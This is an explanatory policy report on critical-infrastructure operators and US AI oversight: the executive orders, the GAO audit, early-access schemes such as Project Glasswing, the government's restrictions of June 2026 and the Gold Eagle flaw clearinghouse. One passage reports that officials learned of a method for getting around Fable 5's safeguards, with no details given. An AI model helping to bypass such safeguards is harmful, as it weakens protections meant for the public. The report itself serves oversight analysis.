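# Critical-infrastructure operators in the oversight of AI models: access, duties, information sharing and liability

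## Who the operators are and how they came into AI oversight

Critical-infrastructure operators are the companies and public bodies that run electricity grids, banks, hospitals, water systems, telecoms networks and similar services. Governments have worked with them for decades to guard against sabotage, natural disasters and hacking. More recently, governments have involved them in overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), because operators use AI in their work and attackers can use it against them. In the United States, these efforts consisted of studies and voluntary guidance in 2023 and 2024. By mid-2026 they included a plan to give selected organisations powerful models before their general release.

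### What counts as critical infrastructure

American law has kept the same basic definition of critical infrastructure since 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the definition as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water.

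The definition describes things rather than firms, and officials have had trouble applying it. A national database kept by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A much narrower list of priority assets held 1,404 entries in May 2021. The term "operator" is therefore loose in the United States. It plainly covers water utilities, but shopping centres also belong to a listed sector, although few people have them in mind when they discuss AI and infrastructure.

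Under the European Union's directive on critical entities, each member state had until July 17, 2026 to identify which organisations are critical entities, and must notify each of them within a month. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, if it and its infrastructure are in that country, and if an incident would cause significant disruption. To judge disruption, the state considers factors such as the number of users, the other sectors that depend on the service, and the alternatives available. The European Parliament lists 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Of these, banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt from most of the directive's duties.

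Several kinds of public authority deal with operators. Sector regulators, such as banking supervisors and energy regulators, each supervise one kind of operator. The United States also has sector risk management agencies, which help a sector manage threats and serve as its daily contact in the federal government. The Department of Energy does this for energy and the Treasury for financial services, according to FedVTE's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a federal training page. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the work across sectors. An agency can have a coordinating role without the power to regulate.

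Operators in the same sector also organise to exchange warnings about threats through information-sharing centres, called ISACs in American usage. WaterISAC, for example, serves the water sector.

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers, valves and turbines. Unlike a fault in an office network, a fault in these computers may stop the pumps. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the class changes as developers, the companies that train and release models, produce better ones. Regulators sometimes want a fixed threshold instead. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set one for a proposed reporting rule on cloud providers. It provisionally presumed that a model could help malicious hackers if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations on a sufficiently large cluster.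 Such a threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training and indicates little about what the model can do to a particular substation.

### User, target and source of evidence

An operator can stand in three different relations to an AI model, often all at once, and it learns something different from each.

As a user, an operator runs AI in its own business. The sector agencies counted more than 150 beneficial uses in early 2024, in categories that included forecasting, detecting unusual events and guarding sites. Most adoption at that time was in functions that operators had already partly automated. The operator knows what data the model receives, which equipment its output can reach, whether a person checks that output, and what happens when it is wrong. A developer tests a general product and cannot reproduce every customer's control room. A government tester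 may measure how often the model errs, but the operator can tell whether a given error would cause a needless alarm or close a valve.

An operator can be a target of AI-assisted attacks even if it uses no AI itself. The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* reported that DHS, in its threat assessment for 2024, warned that AI tools could make cyber attacks larger, faster and harder to detect, and named pipelines and railways among the possible targets. An operator knows which old equipment is still in service, which of its weak points an outsider could reach, and how long staff could keep the service going by hand. It also sees the attacks that reach it, though it often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI. A developer may notice suspicious requests to its own model, but it does not see the operator's network or attacks prepared with a competitor's model.

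An operator becomes a source of evidence when it records and shares what it learns, or when it tests a model so that others can judge it. It can then compare a model's laboratory score with its results in a working plant, compare two suppliers' models on the same job, or report whether a flaw flagged by a model exists in the installed equipment. This is the knowledge overseers most lack, and they do not get it automatically. The Congressional Research Service points out that the private sector owns much American infrastructure, and that a firm that promptly reports an incident may face reputational, legal or regulatory consequences. The evidence is also limited because an operator sees only its own systems and seldom knows how the developer trained the model, so its experience may not apply to other plants.

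### Executive Order 14110 and the safety board

Executive Order 14110 dealt with operators mainly through the agencies that oversee them. Its section on critical infrastructure, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the sector agencies and the agencies with regulatory authority 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, and required a new assessment every year. It only encouraged independent regulators to contribute. DHS had 180 days to incorporate the government's general guidance on AI risk into safety guidelines for operators. Within 240 days of those guidelines, White House officials were to coordinate work towards making all or suitable parts of them compulsory. DHS published the guidelines in April 2024, which put that deadline near the end of the year.

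The order also created the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise DHS and the operators. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists all 22 founding members. Ten of them ran technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of the rest were public officials, academics and leaders of civil-rights and policy groups. Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman had seats, but no bank, hospital or utility company did. Companies that would supply the models were therefore much better represented than those that run essential services. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* reports that at the board's first meeting, in May 2024, members named a reluctance to share information within industries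 as one of the obstacles to using AI safely.

The board's main product was a framework that DHS published in November 2024. It divided responsibility among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, operators, civil society and the public sector. It also sorted the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists operators' responsibilities as strong cybersecurity, protection of customer data when they adapt a model, and openness about where they use AI. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that people should take part in consequential decisions that could harm the infrastructure.

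Developers and operators were to share information with each other. Developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities, support independent assessments of the riskier ones, and enable operators to assess risks themselves. Operators were to monitor how AI systems performed and share the results with developers and researchers, who could then relate a model's behaviour to its real-world effects. An official document therefore treated operators as a source of evidence 18 months before the government planned early access to models.

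The DHS framework was entirely voluntary. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) contrasted it with the EU AI Act, which places legal requirements on AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said he expected board members to apply the framework and persuade others to do so. Information-sharing centres helped to spread it. For example, WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) urged water utilities that used or were considering AI to read the framework. This does not show how many operators followed it.

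### The audit of the sector assessments

In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviewed the first set of yearly assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 17 assessments from nine agencies, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO drew six steps from federal guidance on risk and checked each assessment against them.

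| Step | Assessments that met it fully (of 17) | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two gave only part of it, such as a method without its sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Likelihood, in all but one; one assessment skipped the step |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure that combined likelihood with harm |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | One assessment skipped the step |
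| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

GAO gave the absence of risk levels as one reason why agencies had not matched safeguards to risks. A level of risk combines the probability of an event with the harm it would do. Most of the agencies described threats, weaknesses and possible harm, but without probabilities they could not rank a rare disaster against a frequent nuisance or say which safeguard should come first.

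The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed at which uses of AI were changing, and a lack of data. GAO also blamed DHS, which had not asked for likelihood, level of risk, or a match between safeguards and risks in its guidance and template of late 2023. Most agencies said they had followed that guidance, so the results probably reflect a faulty form more than careless agencies. But a better form would not have supplied the missing probabilities. CISA officials said there was little historical data on AI in these sectors. Operators' records of faults and attacks are an obvious place to look for more, though even those would contain little about attacks made with new models.

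GAO checked only whether each assessment contained the right parts, so an agency could have completed all six steps and still misjudged the danger. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors because the material was sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether energy did better than water.

CISA had already issued a better template in August 2024, which asked agencies to match safeguards to uses of AI and to quantify or rank risks. GAO judged that the template still did not fully cover likelihood and the level of risk, and recommended that DHS quickly close the gap. DHS agreed and set a target date of March 31, 2025.

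### The break of 2025 and the change of spring 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the month the agencies' second round of assessments was due. That March he signed another order, which began a review of federal infrastructure policy. DHS has since told GAO that nobody can develop sector assessments until the part of the review on the agencies' roles is complete. The recommendation remains open. In July 2026 the estimated completion date was March 31, 2027, two years after the original target.

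DHS also closed the forums where operators and officials met. On January 20, 2025, its acting head ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, according to a protest letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). DHS then abolished the AI safety board, effective March 7, through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

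The same notice abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was much older, and operators probably missed it more. The think tank FDD (2026) writes that for nearly two decades the council had let operators and officials discuss sensitive risks without the open meetings that federal law normally requires of advisory bodies. DHS confirmed in January 2026 that it was working on a replacement. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reported that none had appeared by April. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that CISA announced the successor on June 30.

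By spring 2026 the problem had changed because developers had models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find vulnerabilities (flaws in software or equipment that an attacker could exploit) at scale. Defenders can use these models to find and fix flaws, but they need to do so before attackers with similar models exploit them. A software maker can write the fix, but the operator has to install it, sometimes on equipment that it cannot switch off without cutting a service. Even a complete yearly assessment by a federal agency is too slow to keep up with flaws found this way.

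The government responded with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The order provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to models and for a clearinghouse for the flaws that AI finds, which launched in July as Gold Eagle. Its first major section covers the use of AI to defend federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. The order keeps to the voluntary approach of the 2024 framework. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require developers to get a licence or advance clearance for their models.

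## Early access to unreleased models and the choice of trusted partners

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may let federal officials examine a powerful model before its release and then work with them to choose which other organisations get early access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the scheme in little more than a page. Officials settled the details in August 2026 in a framework that the White House kept private. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were already running their own access programmes, and the government had intervened in both companies' releases.

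### How Section 3 works

Under Section 3, the Treasury, the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in the order) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the scheme. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber operations, and Homeland Security acts through CISA.

The departments had to build classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model exceeds that threshold. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA, but none of them can veto the decision. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right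 to see the assessment of its own model.

Only a model's cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that often misread the sensors in a power station could endanger an operator and still fall outside the scheme. The threshold differs from those in other AI laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points to laws in California, New York and Illinois that base their thresholds on training computation, with the same figure of 10^26 operations as in Executive Order 14110. A developer can count operations itself, but because this scheme's threshold is secret, it has to ask the government whether a model meets it. Section 3 lets it ask while the model is still under development.

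A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Latham & Watkins stresses that this period comes before the planned release to "other trusted partners", not before the public release. If a developer wanted its partners to have a model on October 1, officials could receive it on September 1. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public release, so it does not guarantee operators a head start of any set length. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. According to CIO Dive, technology executives and some presidential advisers thought that was too long, and President Trump decided on May 21 not to sign the draft.

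Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner or set out selection criteria, an application procedure, or a rule for cases where the developer and the officials disagree. It also does not require partners to test the model or report what they find. An operator that is not chosen has no remedy under the order, because Section 5 rules out any right enforceable in court.

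### Why the review is not compulsory

The last paragraph of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. Developers can choose not to take part, and those that do wait at most 30 days before sharing new models with trusted partners. Some press accounts got this wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reported that the order "requires a 30-day government review" before developers can share them.

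Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a narrower objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank. He objects that the NSA can label a model as covered using a test the developer can neither see nor contest, so a company can decline to join the programme and still have its model labelled. He is right that the label does not depend on the developer's consent. However, the label creates no duty under the order, and the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

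The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Officials already had some experience with early access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other leading developers. In early May 2026 the government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CIO Dive reported that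 NIST later removed its announcement of the new agreements without explanation.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI has far less staff and computing power than the big technology companies. In June, Senator Budd asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). For operators, the main change in the order is that outside organisations can use a model before its release, whereas the agreements with NIST involved only the developer and government testers.

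### Help for small operators under Section 2(c)

Small operators appear in a different part of the order. Section 2(c) gave CISA, on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security, until July 2 to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools and services. These tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

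This provision does not guarantee early access, because CISA could satisfy it by helping a community bank use a covered model after its release, or by offering the bank a simpler tool. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for wider services to states and local authorities, since the order relies on existing budgets.

Small operators may also lack the staff to use such a model. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, described the work involved at a panel the day after Trump signed the order. According to Broadband Breakfast, he said an organisation has to run the model, check that its findings are real, decide which matter most and then install patches across its systems, and that many organisations cannot do this. A rural hospital might therefore gain more if the maker of its software used the model and sent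 it a fix to install.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic had started choosing partners two months before the order. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme's launch page, names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase, a bank, is the only one outside the technology industry. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

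Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It also promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. In its announcements, Anthropic did not mention any matching duty for partners to report to it or to the government. Partners evidently reported something, because Anthropic published their combined results.

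On May 22 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version checked with an older Anthropic model.

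These totals come from Anthropic and its partners, and most of the flaws remain secret until users have patches. The evidence is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and six outside security firms checked most of the findings that people assessed.

| Anthropic's scan of open-source software, to May 22, 2026 | Number |
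|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people then assessed | 1,752 |
| Genuine vulnerabilities among those assessed | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those assessed | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported vulnerabilities with a patch | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overstated the severity of more than a quarter of the assessed flaws. That matters to an operator deciding whether to shut down equipment for an urgent repair. The 530 reports include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers preferred to get them directly. Few of the reported flaws had patches, partly because many reports were recent. Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

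On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new group included organisations from the power, water, health care and communications sectors, which had few members in the first group. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not list, before it got access.

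Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large operators and suppliers of widely used software, and many of the new partners were suppliers. A rural hospital could hardly qualify, although it may use software from a supplier that does. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

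### OpenAI's restricted cyber access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels with progressively looser safeguards, according to the news site Claw Times. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard restrictions. Verified defenders could use the model more freely for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. A small group of users responsible for securing critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that would also help with simulated attacks and controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable.

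By late 2026 OpenAI was also supplying public bodies in Europe through a programme called Daybreak. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Most of these bodies help protect operators and do not run essential services themselves.

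The published results are smaller than Glasswing's but easier to check. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all of which have fixes. Poland's incident-response team, CERT Polska, found six in the operating system of MikroTik routers with the help of OpenAI models. Its researchers tested the findings on real devices and confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. ENISA and the EU institutions' own security team also reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws that they assessed, but that figure covers all the models together, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's performed alone.

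### The government's interventions of June 2026

The ban on licensing in Section 3 applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws. The government used one of these powers ten days after the order.

Anthropic had just launched two models. Fable 5 was open to all users, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On June 12 Anthropic received a letter under the export-control laws that required it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make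 sure it complied.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that used the method to find a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account of the dispute, and the government did not publish its evidence.

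The operators in Glasswing thus lost Mythos 5 without warning after only a few days, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners presumably kept Mythos Preview, which they had been using since the spring. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI, which could be awkward for a hospital or utility with foreign staff.

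Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days after that, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Glasswing had about 200 actual or prospective members by then, so some operators probably waited longer than others.

On June 26, the same day as that partial permission, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked for the limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Because the model was new, no operator lost a tool it was already using, but most had to wait for the general release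 in July. OpenAI did not name the 20 companies or disclose their industries, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them ran a critical service.

Accounts differ on how the companies were chosen. OpenAI described the limit as a request it had voluntarily accepted. It sent officials the names of customers and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. But Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. Unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman against a public release without prior approval from government agencies. The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic the export-control letter less than two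 weeks before.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the United States has an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. The events of June partly support him. Both cases took place before the new framework existed, and OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. But a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme now knows that the government can also force restrictions on a model. An operator that depends on early access has to plan for losing it at short notice.

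### The framework of August 2026

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Outsiders know about the framework almost entirely from unnamed people whom officials or companies had briefed.

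According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear definition. "Closed-source" means that the developer keeps the model on its own or a contractor's computers, whereas anyone can download and modify an open model. The order itself does not distinguish between closed and open models. If the report is right, the framework will not give operators early access to open models, even those that are good at hacking. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) observes that this definition excludes the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. The exclusion matters more because these models come close to the American frontier.

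During the 30 days, the government is to keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, who might otherwise use a model inside the company while officials were still reviewing it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the product an operator would eventually use, but leaves the developer less time to correct a serious fault before launch.

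Axios could not establish who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. It is also unclear how much of the scheme was running. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One noted that his remarks did not show that companies had begun to supply models through the programme.

The White House had still not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News (2026). Later announcements dealt with other matters. On September 29 six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump announced a new interagency body in October, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult critical-infrastructure providers, among others, and report within 120 days. On December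 3 officials met the accord's signatories and agreed dates for hiring auditors and setting up controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which describes that meeting, does not mention the framework or the trusted partners.

### The dispute over selection

Critics disagree about whether the government's discretion or the AI companies' is the problem. Legis1 (2026) reports that Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told a House hearing on June 4 that the order creates a "tiered regime", in which companies on good terms with the administration get the best defensive tools and others do not. Garg of Comcast was more concerned about AI companies making decisions in private that affect the public. He wanted a "public and transparent and well-coordinated process", like the one the software industry began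 to build in the 1990s for disclosing vulnerabilities. He warned that without it, organisations essential to protecting infrastructure might be left out.

The favouritism Guariglia alleges is a real risk, but there is little evidence yet that it has happened. The order would not prevent it, because it contains no criteria for checking a choice of partner. The administration has also been in open conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military use, though a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. But Anthropic is a developer, and no one has shown that officials turned away an operator for political reasons. Glasswing created its own tier before the order, based on the reach of an organisation's software.

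The most detailed proposal comes from Mingyan (Iris) Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026). She objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings and experience with the agencies involved. The agencies would still make the final decision.

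This arrangement would make the assessors independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate them. A centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to contradict the NSA, although it could still find errors in a test.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. Amy Robertson of MITRE, which runs research centres for the government, advised on the same panel as Garg that those who get early access should be able to act on the findings and share what they learn. That makes good use of a short head start, but it favours large firms with security teams. Criteria based on exposure would admit more small utilities and hospitals, but many of them could not use the model without help. Officials would still have to choose between these approaches,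 but if they published the criteria, operators could see what they had chosen and object.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the scheme secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could avoid the label by training a model to score just below the threshold. An analysis in Semafor adds that an early view of new models may help the government in both cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. These arguments justify hiding the tests and the results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules on who may become a partner. The order does not classify the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official who defended withholding it said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A list of partners might help thieves choose a target, but criteria need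 not name anyone, and Anthropic named its launch partners without apparent difficulty.

Secrecy also affects competition. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right has called for publication. Operators have a similar interest, since they may want to know whether a model went through the review before they buy it.

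The best argument against adding procedure is that it causes delay. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in June that China was three to six months behind. If so, every week that operators wait for a model uses up part of their advantage. This is a stronger argument against Liu's outside assessors, who would add work to each review, than against published criteria, which officials would need to write only once and could revise between releases.

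## Reporting and patching the software flaws that AI models find

When an AI model finds a flaw in a power company's software, the company is no safer until someone writes and installs a fix. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for such flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators. The government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026, 12 days after the deadline. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, checks the rest and passes the important ones on for repair. It cannot require anyone to send a report, write a patch or install one.

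### Who runs Gold Eagle and what it has published

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning so that participants do not all search the same software. The clearinghouse must also find and validate vulnerabilities, decide which repairs come first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. The Treasury leads it and consults the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

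The choice of the Treasury is contentious. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) suggests that one reason for the choice is that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, told the publication that this kind of work depends on trust. She said researchers and software makers have dealt with CISA and the older coordinators for years but have no such relationship with the Treasury.

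The White House (2026) said that open-source groups and infrastructure companies had helped to build Gold Eagle using existing federal authorities and resources, and that it had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The White House named no companies and gave no figures. Anthropic has said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on the launch. CISA issued a fact sheet on August 14, but the government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received or validated, or how many patches followed. Moussouris advised officials to measure repair rates and times from the start, because otherwise nobody will know whether the programme helped.

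Private figures are a poor substitute. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris writes that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs Anthropic reported had patches. She also says that Anthropic's public dashboard had shown 27 fixes since May 22, the day Anthropic itself reported 75 patches for its most serious findings. These patch counts are too inconsistent to give a repair rate, though all are small compared with the number of genuine flaws.

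### The path of one report

Suppose a large water utility uses an AI model to examine the software in its plants and gets 200 findings. One is a flaw that lets someone outside log in to the pump controls without a password. The utility did not write this software and cannot repair it. To get the flaw fixed, it has to tell the maker, either directly or through the government, and it alone decides whether to do so.

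Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that officials had given little detail about how they would protect companies that report flaws. A company might therefore hesitate to disclose a flaw that has no fix yet.

Accounts differ on where a flaw report goes first. Cybersecurity Dive's article on the launch of Gold Eagle says that anyone can report to it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where people who find flaws, software makers and coordinators share information confidentially. The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has run VINCE since 2020. But *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle as a separate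 platform that gathers AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE.

CISA's statement in August fits the law firm's account better. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle is an additional channel, and reports that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. CISA also tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosures, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The water utility would therefore probably send its 200 findings to Gold Eagle, and a researcher with a single flaw would go straight to VINCE.

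The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* for VINCE is a good guide to what a useful report contains. The utility names the product and version and describes the flaw, if possible with a working demonstration. It explains what access an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and which tools it used to find the flaw. It may use a pseudonym and may ask the coordinators not to give its contact details to the software's maker. It then gets an email with a tracking number, and the report stays "pending" until the coordinators accept it, as the center's *Case Handling* manual explains. The coordinators may ask questions first.

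CISA said it would launch VINCE-NT, a successor to the website for these reports, on September 17 and would require its use for all reports to CISA after November 17.

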